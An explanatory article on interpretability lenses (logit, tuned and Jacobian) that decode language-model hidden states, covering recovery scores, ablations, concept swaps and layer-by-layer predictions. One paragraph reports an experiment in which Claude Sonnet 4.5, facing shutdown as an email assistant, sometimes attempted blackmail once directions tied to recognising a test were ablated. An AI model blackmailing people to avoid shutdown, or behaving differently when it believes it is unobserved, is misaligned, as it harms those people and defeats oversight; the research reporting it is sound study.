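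In one of the examples, the model must work out that a planet is Mars and then give its colour. Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth. The Jacobian lens shows "color" first, then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives uninterpretable fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens already shows "red" at layer 38 and keeps showing it up to the output, while "Mars" appears in some of its readouts at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt and five others to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the six sets are better evidence than these examples of how often those weaknesses occur.

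*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, gives a similar example that is easy to reproduce on a small open model. It prompts Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, with "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24, after which body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. The article used a ready-made lens from Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform that has published fitted lenses for dozens of open models.

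The score counts a concept if it appears at any layer, so it doesn't show whether the lens shows the concept at the layer where the model computes it. It also measures only whether the lens shows a concept the model should be using, not how often it shows irrelevant ones. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed hidden states along each lens's directions, and changes along the Jacobian lens's directions affected the output most.

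### Agreement with the next token

The ranking reverses when the test is how well each lens matches the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens is worst, with a higher KL divergence from the final-layer distribution than even the logit lens through most of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor agreement with the next token desirable, because the lens is meant to show concepts that may affect the output much later. Poor agreement is not an advantage in itself, since a random readout would also agree poorly, but the lens also does best at recovering intermediate concepts, which supports their interpretation. A tuned lens is still the better choice for following a prediction trajectory or measuring how close an early layer is to the output. A curve of KL divergence from the final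 distribution would penalize the Jacobian lens for showing "Mars" when the next token is "red".

Part of the poor agreement may come from the Jacobian lens's lack of a constant term. A linear approximation to the later layers would normally include a constant to represent whatever those layers add on every input. The Jacobian lens only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so it cannot learn the general boost to common words that a tuned lens can get from its bias.

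Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses directly in Sonnet 4.5. They measured the cosine similarity between two lenses' directions for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary. They then compared the lenses' decoded distributions on ordinary text using symmetric KL divergence, which combines the divergence of each distribution from the other.

| Depth | Cosine between directions | Agreement between readouts |
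|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | About 0.9 for logit and tuned; Jacobian nearly orthogonal to both | Almost none for any pair |
| About 38 to 58 | Jacobian and logit rise from near 0 to about 0.7 | KL between Jacobian and logit stays near its peak |
| About 62 to 92 | Not reported | Jacobian and logit converge; tuned stays apart |
| Last few layers | Close to 1 for all pairs | KL near zero and the same top token |

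In the early layers, the logit and tuned lenses have very similar directions but produce very different distributions. The cosine compares only the matrix part of the tuned lens, not its learned bias. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell to nearly zero. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the translator's matrix has almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the next token comes almost entirely from adding this constant bias.

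They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. This is slightly overstated, since the hidden state is still added to the bias and can shift the result. But the finding fits the preference for common tokens that Gupta and colleagues saw in the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. It also weakens one argument for gradual refinement, because a tuned lens can have much lower perplexity than the logit lens in the early layers by learning which words are common, without decoding anything more from the prompt.

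### Results on other models

An outside group that saw an advance draft of the paper reproduced its broad findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on only 25 sequences and skipped the first four tokens of each, whose hidden states were unusually large. They also fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on four sequences, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. They reported reasonable results but checked this lens less carefully.

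Wang and Reid reran the six sets of prompts on models with different designs. On Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer, the Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses on all six. On Nemotron-3.5, which combines attention with recurrent Mamba-2 layers, it beat the logit lens on only one.

This may be because Mamba layers also keep information in their recurrent memory, outside the hidden state. When Wang and Reid fitted a Jacobian lens to that memory in Mamba-2, the recovery score was 0.80 for order of operations and 0.71 for typing errors, compared with 0.46 and 0.30 for the lens on the hidden state. A low score can therefore mean that the concept is stored somewhere the lens does not read.

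Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, need a different target. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) first treated each loop as another layer and took derivatives of the final state, as in a standard transformer. This failed on both looped models tested, but the same fitting procedure produced usable lenses with a different target layer.

The advantage over the logit lens can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for tokens that can be decoded from Minerva-7B's layers but are missing from its output. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found such tokens on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The difference was clearer in individual early readouts. At 16% of the depth, the Jacobian lens showed the names of other painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, while the logit lens showed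 nothing related.

The strongest negative result comes from a post by a self-described beginner, in which the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 medium, the post counts one win for the Jacobian lens in 23 layers but calls it a rounding error, since the ranks there were 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token. A tuned lens is trained to predict the same thing, and the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting it in Sonnet 4.5. So the test confirms that the Jacobian lens is a poor next-token predictor, but it doesn't show that the lens fails to recover intermediate concepts.

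A second test in the same post is stronger evidence against the lens because it compared predictions up to five tokens ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose. The logit lens still did better at every distance. In GPT-2 small, the gap at layer 9 was between 8 and 9 nats, equivalent to a probability at least 3,000 times higher. But a concept that could influence later text need not be the exact word three tokens ahead, which is often "the" or a comma. Neither test used prompts with a known intermediate step, and a model as small as GPT-2 may be unable to do much multi-step reasoning within its layers.

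Too little data probably doesn't explain the failure, since refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed almost nothing. The choice of positions mattered more. In the early layers, leaving out the first 16 tokens of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's average rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The logit lens still did much better, with ranks between 1 and 43. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first tokens in Sonnet 4.5, so the best settings for one model may not suit another.

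*Anthropic's J-Lens* traces the poor next-token agreement in GPT-2 medium to a few directions that the fitted matrix amplifies about ten times as much as the rest of the state. They favour grammatical words and punctuation over words with more content. The analysis corrects this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$J_l' = J_l + \lambda I$$

Agreement with the next token improved at every layer as $\lambda$ increased. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a very large $\lambda$ turns the readout into the logit lens, which already did better on this test. But at layer 12 the combination scored 0.294 and the logit lens scored 0.275, so the Jacobian contributed something there. Some of the measurements in this analysis used only 32 samples.

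### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Barez and colleagues report that its readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In later layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early noise comes from the model or the lens. The early layers may mainly parse the text, in which case there would be few concepts to find. Alternatively, concepts may already be present in a form that an average derivative can't decode, because so many nonlinear layers lie between them and the output. Yan and colleagues measured two errors in Qwen3-8B, and both were largest far from the output, which makes the second explanation plausible.

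One way to test the second explanation is to keep the nonlinear layers. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani et al., 2026) runs a hidden state through the rest of the model with attention to all other positions blocked. The MLPs still work, but the hidden state is the only source of information about the prompt. By default, the method also weakens the updates in the last fifth of the layers to reduce the shift towards the next token. Across 18 language models, the target concept was among the top ten tokens 24.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.8% for the Jacobian lens. It also tended to appear at earlier layers.

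These results suggest that early states contain more information than a linear readout can recover. They don't establish that the model has already computed the concept at that layer, because a later MLP can still look up "Victoria" with attention blocked. The answer may therefore appear too early, as with the tuned lens.

### Concepts that are not single words

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the user has to recognise that the two tokens belong together. A concept with no close match in the vocabulary may not appear at all.

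The tokeniser therefore limits what the lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The group that reproduced the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B noticed such phrases in the readout after ambiguous lines, such as "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break. Words for "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The group considers this finding preliminary. If it holds up, a model with an English vocabulary could represent the same uncertainty but have no token for it that the lens could show.

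The readout is also an unordered collection of words. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, "spider", "legs" and "eight" show that three concepts are present but not how the model relates them. At some layers and positions the top tokens make no sense, and the researchers can't tell whether this is noise or a concept they failed to recognise. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, instead describe a hidden state in free text. This text can express phrases and relationships, but the method needs much more compute and may add details that are not in the state.

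## Testing whether the model uses what a readout finds

A lens can decode a concept that the model isn't using, because its matrix can pick up information along directions that don't affect the later layers. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and gave it one of four kinds of task. The Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four. The researchers then replaced Spanish with French along the lens's directions. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the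 passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so for that task it must have been getting the language from some other part of the state.

A readout can also find a property only because that property correlates with another one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories, which may be detecting particular words and predicting the category from them.

A model can use a concept at one position but not at another. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The lens showed the state or country both at the city's name and at the position where the model answers. Replacing the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the answer position.

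Information can remain in a state after the model can no longer use it. Liang and colleagues found this in a small looped transformer that follows chains of relations between entities. They replaced a relation token's state with its state from two loops later, when the model had already used that relation. Accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between unused and used states restored it to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. An average difference can't specify which relation the token represents, so the later state must still have contained that information.

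A model can also use information that a probe barely recovers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer states in vision models that count objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those states. So if a lens doesn't show a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

### Removing a direction

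The simplest test is ablation, which removes the part of the hidden state along a chosen direction. Setting that part to zero can be misleading. Suppose every state has a value near 100 along some direction, whatever the text. The direction contains no information about the prompt, but the later layers may depend on the constant, so zeroing it could ruin the output. Belrose and colleagues instead set the value to its average over a dataset. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and an average state $\bar h$, this gives

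$$r(h,v) = h + \big(\langle \bar h, v\rangle - \langle h, v\rangle\big)\,v$$

Their method, causal basis extraction, looks for the directions that matter most to a lens. It defines the influence of a direction on a function $f$, here the lens, as the average KL divergence between the outputs before and after ablation:

$$I(v;f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

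An optimiser finds the direction with the largest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The search uses 131,072 tokens of text and is slow because it finds the directions one at a time. Belrose and colleagues then ablated each direction in the model itself, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final distribution changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

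In a plot of each direction's influence on the model against its influence on the lens, the trend is nearly flat where influence on the lens is low, then rises. It starts flat because ablating even the least important directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, while their effect on the lens could be much smaller. The later layers therefore respond to some information that the lens almost ignores. The procedure may contribute to this minimum effect because it ablated each direction at every position at once. Attention can bring in the changes from earlier positions, but the lens decodes one position at a time.

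The correlation of 0.89 is good evidence that the tuned lens and the model depend on many of the same directions. Some of it would arise anyway, because removing the variation along a high-variance direction tends to affect almost anything computed from the hidden states. Comparing these directions with arbitrary ones of equal variance would show how much of the correlation this explains.

Causal basis extraction also doesn't reveal what each direction means. To test whether the model uses a particular concept, a user can ablate the lens's direction for the word that names it and, as a control, ablate the direction for an unrelated word instead. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* did this for the concept that each prompt asked about. Ablating the concept's direction left 72% of the originally correct answers correct in Qwen, an ordinary transformer, compared with 71% in Ouro and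 61% in Huginn, which are looped models. All of those answers stayed correct when the unrelated word's direction was ablated.

A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may rebuild what the ablation removed. The same study found that a later loop could reconstruct a concept after one direction was removed, but not after ten were. Testing one direction therefore understated how much the model relied on the states in that loop.

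### Whether the lens and the model change in the same way

A direction can have large but different effects on the lens and the model. Removing it might make the lens favour Vancouver and the model favour Victoria. Belrose and colleagues therefore also measure stimulus-response alignment. The stimulus is the change in the lens's distribution after an intervention, and the response is the change in the model's. Alignment is a weighted cosine similarity between the two:

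$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i r_i^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ and $r_i$ are the changes in token $i$'s log-probability in the lens and in the model, each minus its weighted average over the vocabulary. The weights $w_i$ are the model's output probabilities before the intervention. This weighting keeps the thousands of tokens the model would never produce from dominating the result, as they can in an ordinary cosine between logits.

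The table shows an invented intervention on the toy question about British Columbia, with the question's final-layer probabilities as weights. It lists changes in logits, which give the same result after centring as changes in log-probabilities.

| | Vancouver | Victoria | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Change in lens logit | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Change in model logit | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
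| Lens change, centred | 0.32 | −0.48 | 0.52 |
| Model change, centred | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60 |

The weighted products in the numerator are 0.082, 0.101 and −0.022, which sum to 0.161. Dividing by the two lengths, 0.410 and 0.508, gives an alignment of 0.77. The lens and the model both shift from Victoria towards Vancouver, and their disagreement about "other" has little effect on the result. Without the weights, the cosine would be only 0.25.

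Belrose and colleagues tested the ten most influential directions for each lens at each layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced the part of the state along those directions with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen text, one position at a time. Because the new values come from a real run of the model, the altered state should be less unusual than if those values were set to zero.

Alignment was higher in later layers, which is unsurprising because fewer layers remain between the lens and the output. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This difference is more informative than the rise with depth, but it comes from one small model.

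### Swapping one concept for another

Swapping one representation for another allows a more specific prediction. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. If the model uses the representation that the lens decodes as "spider", replacing it with the one for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues carry out the swap by putting the lens's directions for the two words side by side in a matrix $V$. They find the state's coordinates along them, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, and exchange the two numbers to get $\tilde c$:

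$$h' = h + V(\tilde c - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the right coordinates even if the directions are not at right angles. If the state has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same. In Sonnet 4.5, this changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

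On questions that require several steps, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also produced the matching answer substantially more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions, in all three sizes of Claude.

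The ablation result partly follows from the method, because the Jacobian lens's directions come from derivatives of later states and so should affect those states strongly. KL divergence also measures only the size of a change, not its direction. The swap result is better evidence because a swap succeeds only if the model gives a specific answer that follows from the new concept.

### Different directions for different edits

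Barez and colleagues conclude that the logit and tuned lenses are mainly useful for decoding and of little use for interventions. Zahedi and colleagues found that, at least for the logit lens, its usefulness for interventions depends on the edit. They gave Gemma 3 4B five examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and then a new item, such as France. One edit pushed the state at the last position towards another answer, such as "Tokyo". Another replaced France with Japan at the country's position, leaving the model to compute the capital.

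| | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer where a push succeeds at least 90% of the time, across four tasks | 6 to 8 | 22 to 30 |
| Successful country swaps at layer 20 | 2% | 73% |
| Successful product swaps at layer 21, where the answer is a company | 16% | 45% |

Random edits of the same size as the Jacobian lens's swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time. The logit lens's and Jacobian lens's directions for the same word have an average cosine similarity of only 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, rising to 0.79 at layer 33, the last layer compared. The output layer reads the logit lens's direction, so an edit along it at the last position can stay in the running sum until the model outputs the word. The Jacobian lens's direction represents the word in a form that later layers can still use.

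The Jacobian lens isn't always better than the logit lens for changing a model's reasoning. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* removed directions that kept facts out of Minerva-7B's output, and the logit lens's directions worked as well as the Jacobian lens's. Removing a direction found by a trained linear probe changed the output in only 3 cases, the same number as removing an unrelated word's direction.

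### When a swap fails

A swap can fail even when the model is using the concept. Zahedi and colleagues also replaced a word's whole hidden state with the state from a prompt containing the other word. For antonyms and translations, this produced the new answer 80% to 88% of the time, while swaps along either lens's directions succeeded at most 7% of the time, so the hidden state contained the information but neither lens had the right direction for it.

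The Jacobian lens may have trouble with words that have many meanings, because it averages over contexts. At layer 4, it ranked antonym and translation words about 200th at their own positions, and words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. But it ranked countries first or second from layer 1 onward. A user can therefore check whether the lens shows a word at its own position before relying on a swap.

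Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, of which 76 succeeded. Country swaps succeeded 42 times out of 48, and none of the number swaps did. Swaps succeeded more often when the original concept's direction was strongly present in the hidden state. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the number of successes to 101, so some of the failed swaps had probably been too weak.

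The effect of replacing a state also depends on the layer. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state for Russia with one from a prompt about Japan, the model answered "Tokyo" for replacements at any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards. By then, later positions already contained the information needed for the answer.

### Edited states that the model never produces

An intervention can change the answer by putting the model in a state that would never occur naturally. Even a careful swap might leave the model in a state that represents Japan along one direction and France in every other respect. Double-strength edits push the model even further from its natural states.

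The controls suggest that general damage doesn't explain the successful swaps. In the experiments on Gemma, the Jacobian lens's swaps moved a state by only 1% to 5% of its length, and random edits of the same size almost never worked. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, whereas a damaged model might have given a wrong one. Copying a whole state avoids creating an unnatural mixture at that position, but it replaces everything the model has computed there, so it can't show which direction mattered.

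### Changing a word or changing a thought

Another objection is that adding a lens direction may just make the model output the corresponding word. Tests in which the new concept is also the expected answer can't rule this out. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping soccer for rugby made it output "Rugby", but directly promoting that word would have had the same effect. The spider test avoids this problem because the new answer, 6, is not the word swapped in.

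Another of their experiments separates the two effects. The prompts implied a concept without naming it, for example by describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model was then told to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the direction promotes the word there. In earlier layers, the same ablation barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. The early representation apparently helped the model avoid the word.

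Longer outputs are harder to interpret. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that is about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The ablation may have removed the model's recognition that the scenario was artificial. It may also have stopped the model from writing those words in its reasoning, and their absence could have changed what it wrote next.

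### Directions that overlap

The direction for "spider" might partly overlap with the direction for "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" could then change the answer directly, without the model working out how many legs an ant has. If so, this swap should take effect at about the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. The evidence is less clear in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the group that reproduced the lens found some prompts on which the two swaps worked about equally well.

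Another check is to use the same swap on several questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Overlap with a single answer couldn't explain all three changes, although a general direction for everything related to China might.

The lens's direction might also have its effect because it partly overlaps with a better representation of the concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate direction for each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part that a few Jacobian lens directions could reproduce, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the smaller part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder.

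The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network. They conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to rewrite the concept along the lens's directions. However, holding the coordinates fixed also reintroduces the original concept at every layer, which could counteract a swap that would otherwise have worked through another mechanism.

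## What layer-by-layer predictions show about the model's computation

Interventions can test whether a model uses a particular concept, but most studies of how a whole prediction develops decode every layer with a lens. Their results depend on which lens they use, most of all in the early layers, where the logit lens and the tuned lens support opposite conclusions.

### Common words in the early layers

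Gupta and colleagues sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in English Wikipedia, then used the tuned lens to see how common the top-ranked token was at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, ten very common tokens dominate the first layer. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent ranked first for only about 10% of the texts in the early layers, but this share roughly quadrupled by the last layer. When one of these rarer tokens did rank first at layer 1, later layers almost always replaced it. GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B showed similar patterns. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining. Before attention has brought in much context, the best strategy is to predict common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the text.

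The logit lens gives the reverse result, with rare tokens dominating the early-layer predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens itself. Their explanation is reasonable because nearly every token in the vocabulary is rare, so a readout that picks tokens more or less at random will almost always pick a rare one.

The common words could equally come from the tuned lens, because a readout trained on KL divergence falls back on them when the hidden state carries little information about the next token. Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, but the lens's training rewards this match, so it would be expected whether the common words come from the lens or the model. They also retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most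 common early prediction. This is better evidence that the common words come from the model, although "the" may have risen along with other common words if their unembedding directions are similar.

A bias in the lens would not have to appear at every layer, although some have argued that it would, because the lens needs to fall back on common words only where the state is uninformative. Those states seem to be mainly in the early layers, where the lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 relies on a constant bias. The early states therefore probably contain little that a linear readout can use to predict the next token, but this doesn't show that the model itself ranks "the" first.

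The same problem affects a second finding. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers, but a readout that predicts "the" for almost any text will match the final prediction at early layers whenever that prediction is "the".

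This problem affects answers to factual questions less because they are seldom common words. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token emerged around layer 27 of 32, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Earlier tokens can make later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City". A translator can learn that association too, so the model itself may arrive at these predictions somewhat later than the measured layers.

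*Darkness Visible* (2026) measures how often each layer of a 12-layer model predicts the actual next token, over 204,800 tokens.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 (output) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The two lenses give different results for the early layers, but both show most of the improvement between the fifth and tenth layers. The tuned lens's 9% after one layer is modest, given that "the" alone makes up 4% to 5% of English Wikipedia.

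### Finding the options and choosing one

Gupta and colleagues tested models on questions with a fixed set of answers, giving them four worked examples before each new question. Some questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D, and others asked whether a text was positive or negative. In the tuned lens's predictions, the valid answers reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which of them ranked first.

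To check this, they copied the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question, at the same layer. When they did this in Pythia-6.9B's early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied it beyond a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The later layers could still attend to the MMLU question, but they no longer changed the kind of answer.

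The tuned lens located this change well in three of the four models. In Llama-3-8B, it placed the change too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an allowed answer, ranked among the top tokens.

The abrupt jumps in accuracy that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found with the logit lens may belong to the second stage, when the model turns an answer it has already worked out into a letter. In Qwen3-4B the jump came at layer 25 on all four of their question sets, which ranged from common sense to graduate-level science, and fine-tuning on thousands of further questions didn't move it. If the jump came from retrieving facts, its layer would probably vary with the subject. The jump was also sharper when the options were labelled with letters or ordinary numerals than with Roman numerals.

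### What the second half of the network adds

If a model has its candidate next tokens by the middle of the network, the remaining layers may have less to compute. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They compared each layer's update with the hidden state it adds to. Relative to the state's length, the updates stayed fairly large through the first half of the network, then dropped sharply and grew again only in the last few layers. The cosine between update and state was mostly negative in the first half, meaning the layers partly erased existing content. It turned positive around the middle, as the layers began to strengthen existing content.

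Hidden states grow with depth, so later updates are relatively smaller in any case. But growth alone would more likely cause a gradual decline than a sharp drop.

They also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what later layers added, but affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a late layer only at earlier positions, the predictions at later positions hardly changed. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction without computing much that other layers or positions use. This is partly because of the architecture, since a layer's output can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and a late layer has few layers above it.

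None of these tests uses a lens, but the logit lens shows a change at about the same middle layer. The KL divergence between its prediction and the final output starts to fall there, and their top five tokens start to overlap more. On its own, this might only mean that the hidden state is approaching the format that the unembedding reads. Together with the skipping results, it is fairly good evidence that the second half of the model's layers mostly refines the output distribution.

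How much of the network counts as refinement depends heavily on the measure. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) estimated where Qwen2.5 models switch from computing to refining. For the 32-billion-parameter chat model on common-sense questions, the change of sign in the cosine put the switch 69% of the way through the network, which leaves almost a third of the layers for refinement. The switch came at 95% when they used the layer at which logit-lens KL divergence fell below half its maximum, and at 97% when they used the overlap between top-five tokens.

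The KL measure was also unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it placed the switch at 75%, 7% and 89% of the depth on three sets of questions. One very large value in an early layer can raise the halfway mark so much that the next layer's value falls below it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

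Csordás and colleagues expected problems with more steps to make more use of the late layers, since each step needs the result of the one before. They calculated an average layer depth, weighting each layer by how much skipping it affected later positions. This average didn't increase with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used 20 examples for each level. Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent difference between common-sense questions, grade-school maths and competition maths, or between ordinary models and ones trained to write out long reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning models do better because they work through more text, with no more computation per token.

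In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly and found some contrary evidence. Their prompts described a chain of family relations, such as a man's son and that son's sister, and ended just before the word for the relation between the first and last person. Chains had 2 to 10 links, but the answer was always a single token. With the logit lens, the correct answer started to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones in the largest Phi, Qwen and Llama models they tested. In smaller models, accuracy rose at the same layer for every length.

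A lens can show when an answer becomes readable but not when the model starts computing it, so Curth and colleagues also copied hidden states between stories that differed in one relation. They found that models generally used more layers to combine information across positions as the chains got longer. This pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the training did not have to preserve their general language ability. Pretrained models thus appear to adjust the number of layers they use slightly. The earlier studies averaged over every token of a long answer, which could easily hide such a small effect.

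### Prediction depth

An example's prediction depth is the number of layers after which its top prediction stops changing. It would be low for the toy question about British Columbia, because Vancouver already leads at the early layer. Belrose and colleagues took this measure from Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur's (2021) work on image classifiers and asked whether the predictions that settle late in the network are also those the model learned late in training.

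They used Pythia 12B because its developers released 143 evenly spaced snapshots from its training. For each multiple-choice question, they found the earliest snapshot after which the model's answer no longer changed, and compared it with the prediction depth in the finished model. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two for seven of the eleven tasks they report.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
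|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (physical common sense) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 76% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.59 | −0.34 | F1 of 0.38 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 70% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.56 | 0.29 | 65% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 21% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.41 | −0.10 | 53% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 0.16 | 0.35 | 60% |

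With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks and higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. The logit lens gave a negative correlation on two tasks, which suggests that logit-lens depths can be almost meaningless on some tasks, perhaps because a bias towards one answer persists until late in the network.

Belrose and colleagues interpret prediction depth as a measure of difficulty. However, both of the correlated measures depend on when the model's answer settles, whether or not it is right. On LogiQA, which has four options, the model did worse than guessing, yet the correlation was still 0.50. A default answer could produce this result. If a model tends to answer "yes" from the start of training, and its early layers also favor "yes", then questions whose final answer is "yes" will settle early on both measures. Comparing only questions with the same final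 answer would remove this effect.

### Right at an earlier layer, wrong at the last

Predictions can also become less accurate in later layers. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models worked examples with either correct or incorrect answers, followed by a new question, and decoded the intermediate layers with the logit lens. In the early layers, the models behaved much the same with both kinds of example. Their behavior diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with the incorrect examples progressively declined.

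They called this overthinking and traced part of it to attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute one attention pattern. Certain heads in late layers attended to the incorrect examples and copied their answers. Removing these heads reduced the decline, so the effect doesn't come only from the lens.

The logit lens decodes BLOOM and GPT-Neo poorly, so the method didn't work on them. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, using a task about how two sentences relate. With incorrect examples in the prompt, accuracy peaked at around 40% to 45% at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, including its mistakes, so the higher accuracy at an early layer is fairly strong confirmation of the original finding.

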